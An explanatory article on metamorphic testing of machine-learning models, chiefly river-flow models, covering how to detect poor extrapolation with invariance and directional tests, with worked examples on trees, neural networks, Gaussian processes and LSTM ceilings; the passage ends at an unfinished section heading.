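# Metamorphic testing of machine learning models for poor extrapolation

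## Testing a model when no correct answer is available

Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody knows what its correct output should be. A tester runs the program, changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. If the outputs are not related as predicted, something is wrong. Software engineers developed the method in the late 1990s to find programming errors. Researchers now also apply it to machine learning models, including models used under conditions their training data do not cover.

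River-flow models sometimes need testing where no correct answer is available. Hydrologists train such a model to predict the flow at the outlet of a catchment (the land that drains to one point on a river), using years of rainfall, temperature and measured flow, often from hundreds of catchments. A water authority may then want to know how the river will flow in a warmer climate, for which there are no flow measurements to compare with the prediction. *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (Reichert, Ma and colleagues, 2024) starts from this problem, which arises once the change in rainfall or temperature is so large that no data exist to validate the model.

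Developers usually check a trained model by its held-out accuracy. They set part of the data aside, train the model on the rest, and score its predictions on the part it has not seen. For a river model, the held-out part may be later years of the same record, or catchments left out of training altogether. In both cases the data come from the past. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) warned in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of the field, that test data usually fail to represent future data fully. Held-out data also tend to share the biases of the training data, so the score can overstate the model's accuracy, as Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out for language models in *Beyond Accuracy*. For the warmer climate, nobody can compute a score at all, because there are no observations to compare with the predictions.

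A test oracle is a procedure for deciding whether a program's output is correct. Software engineers call it the oracle problem when no such procedure exists or when it is impractical to use. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described a class of "non-testable programs", including programs that people write because they don't know the answer. Machine learning models fit that description well. Zhang and colleagues called the oracle problem for these models "particularly pernicious", since the purpose of a learned model is to answer questions that nobody has answered before.

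### Comparing two outputs

The standard illustration comes from trigonometry. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, imagine a program that computes the sine function and returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could tell by looking whether that is right. But for every x,

sin(x) = sin(π − x),

so the tester can also run the program on π − 12, which is about −8.858. If the two outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

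The original input, 12, is the source case, and the changed input, π − 12, is the follow-up case. The metamorphic relation is the statement of how the two outputs should be related, given how the inputs differ. In general, a metamorphic relation links two or more inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with their outputs f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ), unlike the ordinary checks that programmers write into their code, which must hold within each individual run.

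The relation need not be an equality. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. A Google search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and a search for "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the relation held. Checking this did not require knowing how many web pages contain either term. Many relations hold only under certain conditions. In a road network, the shortest route from a to b is as long as the shortest route from b to a, but only if there are no one-way streets.

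The method and its name come from a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), *Metamorphic Testing*. They observed that testers study the tests that expose an error but usually do nothing more with the tests that pass. They proposed building new tests from the passed ones, on the assumption that the program still contains an error that the earlier tests missed.

One example is a program that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the number 25, the program correctly returns position 6. The tester then looks up the neighbours of 25, 18 and 40, which should be at positions 5 and 7. The program finds neither, because it skips one element whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. The search for 25 succeeded because it didn't need the skipped element.

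Others had used related ideas before the 1998 report. Manuel Blum and colleagues, for instance, had checked numerical programs against identities such as P(x) = P(x₁) + P(x₂). Segura and colleagues credit the report with extending the idea from identities to relations of any kind. The report also acknowledged that someone has to know the subject well enough to supply the relation, which remains a limitation of the method.

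Passing a metamorphic test is only weak evidence that a program is correct. Murphy (2008) noted in *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications*, a thesis proposal at Columbia University, that the two outputs can satisfy the relation and both be wrong. For example, a sine program that returned zero for every input would always satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x).

### From faulty programs to unsuitable models

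Researchers first treated machine learning as one more kind of software with an oracle problem. In *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing*, Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) listed six kinds of changes to a data set whose effect on a learning program is predictable: adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, shuffling the order of the data, reversing it, removing some of the data and adding more. The aim was still to find bugs. If the output did not change as predicted, the program had a defect.

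Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) recognised in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* that this conclusion does not always follow. Their clearest example is the k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a new example by a vote among the k training examples most similar to it. If the tester doubles every value in the data, all the distances double, so the nearest neighbours remain the nearest and the label must stay the same. This follows from the definition of the algorithm, so an implementation that gives a different label contains a fault. Checking a program against such necessary properties is called verification, and it tests whether the programmers built what they set out to build.

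Now suppose that the classifier labels an example A, and the tester deletes all the training examples of class B. Most users would expect the label to remain A. After all, the tester has only removed a competitor. But the deletion can empty places among the k neighbours, other examples move in, and if A had won with half the votes or fewer, class C may now overtake it. Perfectly correct code can break this relation. What the violation reveals is a mismatch between the behaviour of the algorithm and the behaviour its users expect, which may be reason enough to choose another algorithm. Xie and colleagues call this use validation. (The word has a narrower sense in machine learning and hydrology, where it usually means scoring a model on held-out data.)

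They found both kinds of violation in Weka, a widely used collection of machine learning programs. Its nearest-neighbours classifier broke none of the necessary properties but did break some of the merely expected ones. In a tie, it chose whichever label came first in the list, so reordering the labels could change the prediction. The naive Bayes classifier, which works from estimated probabilities, broke necessary properties as well, partly because the program rounded its input values too coarsely.

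In the same paper, Xie and colleagues planted small faults in the two classifiers and measured the held-out accuracy of the faulty programs by cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data is held out in turn. One fault made the nearest-neighbours program overwrite a running sum, so that it measured similarity by a single attribute instead of all of them. On simulated data with clearly separated classes, the faulty program had an average error of 1.55%, against 0.06% for the intact one. Without the intact program for comparison, an error of 1.55% would probably have seemed good. Six of the eleven metamorphic relations exposed the fault. Shuffling the order of the attributes, which should make no difference, changed the prediction in 7.67% of the test pairs. In the naive Bayes program, five of the planted faults left the error unchanged at 0.07%, and metamorphic relations exposed all five.

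A trained river model may have learned the wrong function even if its code is free of faults and its training went as planned. Reichert and colleagues therefore take their relations from hydrology. The tester chooses a change for which the response of the real river is known, "at least qualitatively", and checks whether the model responds in the same way. For example, if rainfall increases by 10% and nothing else changes, flow at the outlet should generally increase. This is validation in the sense of Xie and colleagues, but the expected response is itself a scientific claim, so a violation may mean that the hydrologists have overlooked something.

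Reichert and colleagues present the method as a supplement to scoring against measured data. They cite a 2021 hydrological study by Yang and Chui that found no correlation between a model's accuracy and the consistency of its responses. Reichert and colleagues doubt that accuracy and consistency are always so unrelated, but large gaps between them do occur elsewhere. In *From Principles to Practice*, a satellite-image model with strong overall accuracy broke one expected relation in 47.2% of cases.

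### Invariance tests and directional tests

Invariance tests check relations in which the output should stay the same after the change, and directional tests check those in which it should rise or fall. The sine and shuffled-attribute examples are invariance tests, while the example of the river with 10% more rain is a directional test.

The term "directional expectation test" comes from CheckList, a testing framework for language models that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, with explicit credit to metamorphic testing. Its examples include tests of a sentiment classifier, which labels the tone of a message as positive, negative or neutral. In an invariance test, the tester takes a customer's message to an airline about flying to Cuba and changes "Cuba" to "Canada". The predicted tone should stay the same. In a directional test, the tester instead adds "You are lame." to the end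 of the message, and the predicted tone should not become more positive. Neither test needs a person to label the messages first, so a tester can run them on any unlabelled text. CheckList also includes simple examples with known answers, which it calls minimum functionality tests. These need an oracle, so they are not metamorphic.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the tests on commercial systems from late 2019. Google's sentiment classifier changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases where only a place name had changed, and its output became noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases where a negative phrase was added. Microsoft's failed the same tests in 7.0% and 0.8% of cases. Those systems are long out of date, but *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) still uses CheckList's types of test in a study of models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

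A river model that predicted the same flow every day, whatever the weather, would pass every invariance test. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, published in 2026, describes the same weakness in invariance tests of language models that solve word problems. A model that has memorised an answer will repeat it after a harmless rewording, and the test will count this as a success. The study therefore adds edits that change the correct answer, such as reversing a comparison in the problem. A model that ignores such an edit and repeats its original answer fails the test.

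A directional test can also miss a model that does not respond to a change in the input, depending on how the test defines failure. CheckList counts a failure only when the sentiment score moves the wrong way by more than 0.1, so a classifier whose score stayed the same after "You are lame." was added would pass. To catch such a model, the test must require the score to move in the right direction.

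### Training range, extrapolation and stress tests

The training range of a model consists of the values, and the combinations of values, that its training data cover. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside that range. For example, a river model may have trained on hot summers and on wet summers, but on none that were both. A forecast for a hot, wet summer would then be extrapolation, even if neither the temperature nor the rainfall broke a record. Learned models can be badly wrong when they extrapolate, because the training data do not directly constrain their output outside the training range.

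It can be hard to say where the range of the training data ends. When a model is trained on many catchments, a temperature that is new to one valley may be ordinary in another. Reichert and colleagues thought such a model might handle warming well, by using what it had learned from warmer places, or might generalise poorly. They expected the outcome to depend on the size of the change and the variety of catchments in the training data.

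A stress test uses inputs chosen to be harder or more extreme than usual. It does not always require extrapolation. For example, a message full of typing errors is hard to read, but the training data may contain many like it. When a stress test does go outside the training range, it faces the oracle problem, because correct answers may not be available for the extreme inputs. A metamorphic relation avoids this problem by specifying how the model's output for an extreme input should relate to its output for an ordinary one. The ordinary input (the source case) can come from the historical record, and the extreme input (the follow-up case) can lie beyond it.

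The tester has to check whether the follow-up case lies outside the training range. Adding 10% to the rainfall of an ordinary wet week produces another ordinary wet week, so if the model's prediction moves in the wrong direction, the model has a problem well inside that range. To test extrapolation, the tester can add 10% to the wettest week in the training set, which produces a week wetter than any the model was trained on.

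## How learned models behave outside their training range

A river model given a wetter week than any in its training data will still produce a prediction. The data do not determine that prediction, so it depends mostly on the type of model. Some repeat the value they gave at the edge of the training range, while others continue along a straight line or drift back towards an average. None of these is right in general. Buriticá and Engelke (2024) point out in *Progression* that a method can guarantee accuracy beyond the data only by making additional assumptions about the process that generates them.

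### Flat, straight and mean-reverting predictions

A decision tree sorts the training examples into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 90 mm of rain fell. For a new case, it predicts the average output of the group the case falls into. If 90 mm is the highest rainfall threshold in the tree, days with 130 mm and 300 mm of rain get the same prediction, other things being equal. Random forests average many trees and boosted trees add them up, so their predictions also stay constant once rainfall exceeds the highest threshold in any of their trees.

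Held-out accuracy does not reveal this flatness. *Geographic distribution of the global agricultural workforce every decade* (2024) describes an attempt to project farm worker numbers to 2100 with three tree-based models. All three fitted the existing data well, and the random forest had the lowest cross-validated error, but the models generally failed when projecting future values.

In *Limits of Prediction for Machine Learning in Drug Discovery*, von Korff and Sander (2022) measured how extrapolation affects prediction error by comparing six learning methods on 243 data sets of drug-like molecules. Some data sets were in random order, while others were sorted by the property to be predicted, such as molecular weight, so that each model had to predict values beyond those in its training data. The errors on the sorted data were much larger. Linear methods performed best, though the choice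 of properties favoured them, since a molecule's weight is the sum of the weights of its atoms.

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. Far enough out in any direction, no unit switches on or off any more, and the last piece continues indefinitely. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that the straight line usually starts close to the training data. For an extremely wide network with two layers, they proved that along any direction v from the origin

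f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βh as t grows,

where β is a constant slope for that direction. In their experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly (R² was always above 0.99). The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

The networks extrapolated linear functions well when the training data extended in all directions. The errors were much larger when one input had been constant in the training data. The result also depends on the type of unit. Networks built from tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, extrapolated tanh functions well but not other functions.

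A Gaussian process starts from an assumed average, the prior mean, and corrects it using the training examples that resemble the new input. A function called the kernel measures the resemblance. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the resemblance fades with distance. Far from the data the kernel is almost zero for every training example, so the correction vanishes and only the prior mean is left. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through a case with ℓ = 0.2 and a new input 2 units beyond the data. The kernel is then exp(−50), or about 10⁻²², so the training data have no practical influence on the prediction.

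This return to the mean can reverse a trend. *Gaussian Process with dissolution spline kernel* (2024) includes a model of dissolution curves, which should only rise. When the training data lacked two time points, the fitted curve no longer rose throughout. One remedy is to replace the constant mean with a formula that has its own trend. *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that the choice of mean function affected extrapolation more than any other part of the model.

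### The ceiling of an LSTM

The neural network that hydrologists use most for river flow is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It works through a weather record day by day and carries a set of memory values, c₁ to cₙ, from each day to the next. To produce an output, it first turns each memory value into a hidden value:

hᵢ = oᵢ · tanh(cᵢ).

Here oᵢ is an output gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the memory value to pass on. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, so does hᵢ, however much rain falls. The usual river model then adds up the hidden values with fixed weights Wᵢ and a constant b:

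ŷ = b + W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + … + Wₙhₙ.

No term Wᵢhᵢ can exceed the absolute value of Wᵢ, so

ŷ < b + |W₁| + |W₂| + … + |Wₙ|.

The weights do not change after training, so the right-hand side is a fixed upper limit on the flow the model can predict. Anyone with the weights can calculate this limit without running the model.

Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, derived this limit and calculated it for models of 531 American catchments. When they trained a separate model for each catchment, more than 6,000 daily flows in the held-out test period exceeded the relevant model's limit, compared with only 10 when they trained one model on all the catchments. Large floods anywhere in the training data increase the weights, which raises the limit for every catchment.

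The ceiling can lie below flows in the training data. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, found a ceiling of 73 mm per day (the flow as a depth of water spread over the catchment) for LSTMs trained on 196 Swiss catchments, although the largest flow in the training data was 183 mm per day. Flows above 73 mm made up only about 0.01% of those data, so the models could miss them all and still have a low average error. A network with four times as many hidden values had a ceiling of 120 mm, and adding the American catchments to its training data raised this to 194 mm, still below the enlarged data set's largest flow of 299 mm. In practice, outputs can level off below the ceiling. The Swiss models never predicted more than 60 mm, even for impossibly heavy rain.

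### A worked example

Suppose the true relationship is y = x²/100 and the training data cover x from 0 to 50. The source case, x = 60, and the follow-up case, x = 80, both lie outside the training range. The true output rises by 28, from 36 to 64.

A tree predicts about 25 for both inputs, the value at the edge of its data. A ReLU network that continues with the true curve's slope at x = 50, which is 1, predicts 35 and then 55, though a real network may settle on a somewhat different slope. A mean-reverting Gaussian process returns towards the average of the training outputs, about 8.3. How quickly it does so depends on its length scale, so the table below uses illustrative values of 20 and 9. The table also uses illustrative values for a model with a ceiling of 30.

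A weak sign test requires only that the output does not fall, while a strict sign test requires it to rise. A size test requires the rise to be close to the true rise, which here means within 10% of 28.

| Model | Output at 60 | Output at 80 | Change | Weak sign test | Strict sign test | Test of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relationship | 36 | 64 | +28 | pass | pass | pass |
| Straight continuation | 35 | 55 | +20 | pass | pass | fail |
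| Model near its ceiling | 28 | 29 | +1 | pass | pass | fail |
| Tree | 25 | 25 | 0 | pass | fail | fail |
| Mean-reverting model | 20 | 9 | −11 | fail | fail | fail |

The weak test catches only the mean-reverting model. The strict test also catches the tree, but it passes a model whose output has almost stopped responding. The test of size catches all four, but the tester must know that the true rise is 28, which nobody may know in a real extrapolation. A tester who knows only that the true curve gets steeper can still check that the rise from 70 to 80 is larger than the rise from 60 to 70. The true rises are 15 and 13, while the straight continuation rises by 10 each time and fails.

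The test result also depends on where the source case lies. If the tester starts from x = 40, inside the training range, the tree's output rises from 16 there to 25 at x = 80. The tree then passes the strict test, although all of that rise happened before the edge of the data. The mean-reverting model can also pass the weak test if both inputs are so far outside the training range that its output has already settled at the mean, because the change is then practically zero.

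### New values and new combinations

The worked example has only one input, so it leaves out the other kind of extrapolation, a new combination of familiar values. If a hydrologist adds 4 °C to every day's temperature in a river's record and leaves rain and sunshine unchanged, most of the new temperatures will have occurred before, but perhaps never with so little sunshine for the time of year.

New combinations of in-range values are easy to overlook and can be very common. In *Here be dragons*, Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) studied models that use climate data to predict where a species could live. Their example was an Australian shrub introduced to many other countries. On their world map, 10,785 points had values within the reference range for every climate variable. At 6,617 of these (61%), the variables occurred in combinations that did not fit the correlations in the reference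 data, which checking each variable's minimum and maximum would not have revealed.

A directional test that changes one input and holds the rest fixed can easily create a combination of this kind. Baste and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their experiments, which replaced the rainfall on certain days with more extreme values and left the rest of the weather unchanged. They chose days that were already very wet to keep the weather plausible, but they still could not fully separate the model's response to extreme rain from its response to an unnatural mixture of inputs.

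New combinations can also make a model respond in the wrong direction. Imagine a crop that benefits from sunshine and suffers from heat. Let S and T be sunshine and temperature, measured as departures from normal on comparable scales, and let the true effect on the harvest be

y = 3S − T.

In the training data, sunny seasons are also hot, so S and T are nearly equal. Any formula of the form y = aT + (2 − a)S, including y = 2T, therefore fits those data just as well as the true one. A model that learns y = 2T uses temperature as a stand-in for sunshine. If the tester raises the temperature by one unit and leaves sunshine unchanged, the true harvest falls by 1, but the model predicts a rise of 2. Held-out data would not have revealed the error, because hot seasons are sunny there too. River models can also use temperature as a stand-in.

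Statisticians know this problem from ordinary regression. *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings* reports that strongly correlated inputs can lead to unexpected associations between an input and the outcome, and that the choice among the fitting methods it compared made little difference to predictive performance. Dropping some of the correlated inputs may not help either. *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling* argues that nobody can predict which correlations will change when a model is applied to a new place or period.

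Climate emulators, which are learned models that imitate slower physical simulations, can fail when inputs that were correlated in training vary separately. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) describes an emulator called ACE, trained on data in which warm seas mostly occurred with high carbon dioxide. ACE accurately reproduced the climate of the last 80 years, but its behaviour became unphysical when the researchers made the sea 4 °C warmer than observed or abruptly quadrupled the carbon dioxide. The researchers then produced new training simulations in which the two inputs varied independently. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that some later versions of the emulator appear to rely more on the steady rise of carbon dioxide than on sea temperature. Hydrologists cannot rerun a river's history with independent inputs, so they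 have only the combinations that occurred.

### How much the data cover

Even a long record contains only a small share of the possible combinations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, a set of physical tests for river models, illustrate this with six quantities: rainfall, temperature, the evaporative demand of the air, and the water in soil, snow and the ground. If each is divided into 10 levels, there are 10⁶ possible regimes. A daily record of 40 years has 14,610 days, and each day falls into one regime, so the record can visit at most

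14,610 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.5%

of them. The real share must be lower, because similar days recur.

The percentage depends heavily on how finely one divides the quantities. With five levels instead of 10, there are only 15,625 regimes, and the upper limit rises to about 94%. Many regimes are also physically impossible or irrelevant, such as deep snow in great heat. The 1.5% limit applies only to a single river's record. Nine years of data from 531 catchments amount to about 1.7 million days, which is more than the number of regimes even with 10 levels, though this does not guarantee good coverage.

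Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that modern models extrapolate on almost every new input. Under the common geometric definition they used, a model extrapolates whenever a new input falls outside the convex hull of its training set, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the training set has more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d points, or about 11 trillion when d is 100.

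Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They took 30 of the 512 numbers that a trained network uses to summarise each image, and checked whether test images fell inside the hull of the training images. Only about 1% did for ImageNet, which has over a million training images. Yet image classifiers perform very well on such test sets, so they concluded that being outside the hull does not indicate how well a model will perform.

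The Swiss LSTM river models support this point. Each input sequence had 1,825 numbers, five weather variables for each of 365 days, so nearly every new sequence probably lay outside the convex hull of the training data. The models still predicted flows in later years well, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.84, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

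Extrapolation is not harmless just because it is common, as *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* (2022) argues. In a standard data set for predicting people's incomes, about half of the test cases lay outside the hull, some slightly and others by a wide margin. In a set of patient records, about 15% did, many of them too far outside for the predictions to be medically acceptable. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) recommends also examining the direction in which a case leaves the hull.

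Where the boundary lies also depends on how researchers define extrapolation and encode the inputs. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) counts an input as extrapolation only if at least one of its values is outside the range of the training data, so a new combination of familiar values does not count. Michael, Kæstel-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic analysis of regression models for protein engineering*, note that the same protein can be inside or outside the familiar domain depending on how researchers encode it as numbers.

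For a directional test, the tester needs to report which input or combination of inputs is new and how far it lies from the nearest training data, because saying only that an input is outside the training range gives little information. For example, the tester could report that the follow-up case has 30% more rain than the wettest day in any training catchment, at a temperature that has occurred on wet days before.

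## Choosing the change and the expected response

A directional test needs a model, a change to its input, an expected direction for the output and a threshold for the response. Call the model f and the source case x. The change T turns x into the follow-up case T(x). The expected sign s is +1 if the output should rise and −1 if it should fall. The margin is the change in the output, measured in the expected direction:

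m(x) = s · (f(T(x)) − f(x)).

The test passes if m(x) ≥ τ, where τ is the tolerance.

Suppose a river model predicts a flow of 4.0 mm per day. The tester adds rain, which should raise the flow, and the prediction becomes 4.5 mm. The margin is +0.5. The tester then returns to the original weather and warms the air, which should lower the flow, but the prediction rises to 4.2 mm. Here s is −1, so the margin is −0.2. A negative margin means the prediction moved in the wrong direction.

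### How large the response has to be

Setting τ = 0 gives the weak sign test from the earlier worked example. A model that ignores rainfall has a margin of exactly zero, so it passes this test but would fail with any positive τ. CheckList's rule for sentiment scores is more lenient, equivalent to τ = −0.1.

A fixed positive tolerance is hard to choose, however. Raising rainfall by 10% adds 8 mm to a week with 80 mm of rain, but only 0.1 mm to a week with 1 mm. If τ is 0.5 mm of extra flow, even a perfect model fails in the dry week, because the river cannot gain more water than the tester added. It is better to measure the margin against the size of the change. If Δ is the amount of water added, the tester can require

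a ≤ m(x) / Δ ≤ b.

Li and colleagues use limits of this kind in HydroTuring. One test multiplies the largest storm in a weather record by 2, 5 and 10, and requires runoff to rise by 0.1 to 1.05 times the added rain. The upper limit follows from the conservation of water, with a small allowance. The lower limit is reasonable because the soil in their invented catchment holds at most 320 mm, so a large enough storm must produce runoff. If the storm grows by 400 mm, runoff has to rise by between 40 and 420 mm, so a rise of 5 mm would fail even though it has the right sign.

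Their warming test sets a minimum change in runoff but no maximum. If the air is 3 °C warmer, runoff must fall by at least 0.1 of the change in potential evapotranspiration (PET), the water that the air could draw from soil and plants if water were unlimited. If the air is 3 °C cooler, runoff must rise by at least the same fraction of the change in PET. A model that takes no account of temperature fails this test, but it would pass if the minimum were zero.

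Such limits make the relation test the size of the response as well as its sign, but only loosely. A model passes whether it sends 15% or 95% of the added rain to the river. If a relation requires retraining the model, the tolerance also has to allow for chance differences between training runs. In *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster*, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2019) measured these differences before they applied any relation.

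### A tenth more rain, one degree warmer

Reichert and colleagues tested LSTMs alongside two conceptual models, which describe a catchment with simple equations for stores of water and the flows between them. They made two separate changes to the weather record:

ΔQ(rain) = Q(1.1 · rain, temperature) − Q(rain, temperature)

ΔQ(warming) = Q(rain, temperature + 1 °C) − Q(rain, temperature)

Q is the flow that the model predicts at the outlet. The researchers plotted the differences over time and compared them with the pattern that hydrologists would expect, but set no numerical tolerance for passing.

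The rain change is relative so that dry days stay dry. Multiplying by 1.1 leaves a day with no rain unchanged, whereas adding half a millimetre to every day would make it rain every day. The temperature change is absolute because adding a degree warms every day equally. A 10% increase would leave a day at 0 °C unchanged and make a day at −10 °C colder.

More rain should mean more flow, with the largest increases when the river is already high. Reichert and colleagues add the condition that the change is too small to alter the vegetation or soil, and even then they expect brief exceptions. Higher water travels faster down a channel, so a bigger flood can reach the outlet and recede earlier. For a short while after the peak, the river then carries less water than it would have with less rain. The invented readings below show this effect.

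| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow with the original rain | 2 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 27 |
| Flow with 10% more rain | 2 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 30 |
| Change | 0 | +3 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +3 |

This river behaves correctly and passes a test of the total, but it fails at reading 4 if the test scores each reading separately.

Li and colleagues disagree with this exception, at least for their own catchment. One of their tests adds a one-day storm of 120 mm and allows no reduction in runoff on any later day. But their catchment covers only 250 km², and they treat it as a single unit. The exception of Reichert and colleagues applies to floods that travel a long way. For a long river, a tester would probably have to relax the rule or score total runoff instead of each day's runoff.

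The expected response to warming depends on the catchment. In a warm lowland catchment without snow, warmer air draws more water from soil and plants, so flow should fall, more in summer than in winter. In a high, cold catchment, warming mainly affects snow. Precipitation switches from rain to snow later in autumn, and the snow melts earlier in spring, so flow should rise in those seasons. After the spring rise, flow should fall because the melt ends sooner. At intermediate altitudes, Reichert and colleagues expected the snow pattern in winter and spring and the lowland pattern in summer, with the date of the transition depending on altitude and latitude.

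A relation's domain of validity is the set of conditions under which it is true of the real system. For example, the relation that warmer air reduces river flow on any day is valid for lowland rivers, apart from brief shifts in the timing of floods. It is not valid for mountain rivers, where warmer air in spring can increase flow by melting more snow, so a correct model would fail the test every spring.

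Choosing a different output to check can make the expected response apply to more cases. In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) describe an earlier experiment in which they raised the air temperature by up to 4 °C and checked the average annual flow. A change in the timing of snowmelt mostly shifts water between seasons, so they could expect annual flow to fall in snowy catchments too. They excluded regions with glaciers, where warming can release water stored as ice in earlier years.

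Records of real rivers offer only limited support for these expectations because several conditions usually change at once. Reichert and colleagues cite a worldwide analysis by Ukkola and Prentice (2013), which found that precipitation had increased in parts of Europe and Canada while runoff had decreased. Temperatures had also risen there, so the finding does not contradict a relation that holds temperature fixed.

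Because the expected response depends partly on expert judgement, Reichert and colleagues tested several models, and several trained versions of the LSTM, with the same changes. They distinguish four possible outcomes.

| | The models agree with one another | The models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All respond as expected | Trust in the predictions grows | The signs are right, but the test cannot tell which size is |
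| Some or all respond unexpectedly | All the models share a flaw, or the experts have overlooked something | Some of the models, or the way they were trained, need revision |

### Changing one input or several

Reichert and colleagues changed one input at a time to make the expected response easy to state. They point out that in a realistic climate scenario, rain and temperature would change together and in more complicated patterns.

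Realistic joint changes often have no clear expected sign. Suppose hydrologists estimate that a wetter climate alone would raise a river's annual flow by 12%, and that a warmer climate alone would lower it by 10%. If either estimate could be wrong by a few percentage points, the flow could rise or fall, so a directional test is impossible. Adding the two effects is also an approximation, because extra rain leaves more water in the soil for warm air to evaporate.

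Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, define the options precisely. A model is weakly monotone in input i if raising that input never lowers the output while all other inputs stay fixed:

xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for all j ≠ i imply f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Weak monotonicity is the margin test with s = +1 and τ = 0, applied to every possible pair of inputs. "Weak" refers to holding the other inputs fixed, not to the tolerance. A model is strongly monotone if the output never falls when the chosen input rises, however the other inputs change. A lender might want this for income, so that a higher income never leads to a smaller loan. It would be a bad requirement for rain, since a slightly wetter but much hotter year can leave less water in a river.

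Sharma and Wehrheim also define a version for groups, in which several inputs may rise together while the rest stay fixed. The expected direction of the output is therefore clear as long as all the changes push it the same way. For a lowland river, more rain and cooler air should together raise the flow. Many water authorities care about a warmer and wetter future, which doesn't meet this condition because warming and extra rain push the flow in opposite directions.

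Changing one input at a time can create unnatural combinations, and a model that fails on them might still respond correctly to realistic changes. Wi and Steinschneider found some evidence that this matters, as an LSTM trained on 531 American catchments was more stable when many inputs changed along with the temperature. Starting with single changes is still better, because a joint change can hide a wrong response. For example, if a model wrongly predicts more flow when the air warms, increasing the rain at the same time makes the overall rise look correct.

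### Inputs that depend on the changed one

A tester who changes one input also has to recalculate any inputs derived from it. Many conceptual models, for example, take potential evapotranspiration (PET) as a separate input. If the tester raises the air temperature but leaves PET unchanged, such a model will not simulate more evaporation. A lowland river will then show no response, and the model will fail because of a mistake in the test.

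Long-term averages are easier to forget to update. Along with the weather, the LSTM of Reichert and colleagues received catchment attributes such as the mean daily rainfall and the share of precipitation that falls as snow. If a test raises rainfall by 10% in a catchment with a mean of 3.0 mm per day, the rainfall record then averages 3.3 mm. The inputs contradict each other if the attribute stays at 3.0.

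Reichert and colleagues left the attributes unchanged. To check whether this mattered, they trained another LSTM without the attributes related to rainfall or temperature. Its response to extra rain was practically the same, which suggests that the original model had based that response on the daily record. Li and colleagues, however, raised the temperature inputs of an LSTM for flood forecasting and found a stronger response when they also updated the climate attributes, so part of the model's response depended on the attributes. Updating the attributes is usually more direct than retraining without them, since retraining produces a different model from the one under test.

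Other inputs are only correlated with the changed one. For example, high catchments are colder, so an LSTM can use mean elevation as a stand-in for temperature. Warming does not change elevation, so the tester has to leave that input as it is. Reichert and colleagues removed elevation from the reduced list of attributes to make the model rely instead on inputs with a direct physical influence.

Recalculating an input can require a choice of formula. Wi and Steinschneider warmed the air by 4 °C, left rainfall unchanged, and recalculated PET with both the Hamon and Priestley–Taylor formulas. The Hamon formula is based on temperature. It works well enough for the past, when warm seasons were also sunny, but it exaggerates the increase in PET under warming. The Priestley–Taylor formula accounts for the energy available at the surface and gives a smaller increase.

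They used this difference to test the size of the response. A model that has learned how PET drives evaporation should predict a smaller loss of flow with the Priestley–Taylor values than with the Hamon values. Three conceptual models did so in 212 catchments around the Great Lakes, with median losses of 6% to 9% with Priestley–Taylor and 17% to 25% with Hamon. A model that has learned only that warm weather goes with low flow would predict about the same loss in both cases, so it would pass the ordinary sign test both times but fail the comparison. The tester needs to know only which loss should be larger, not the true size of either.

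### Finding the source cases

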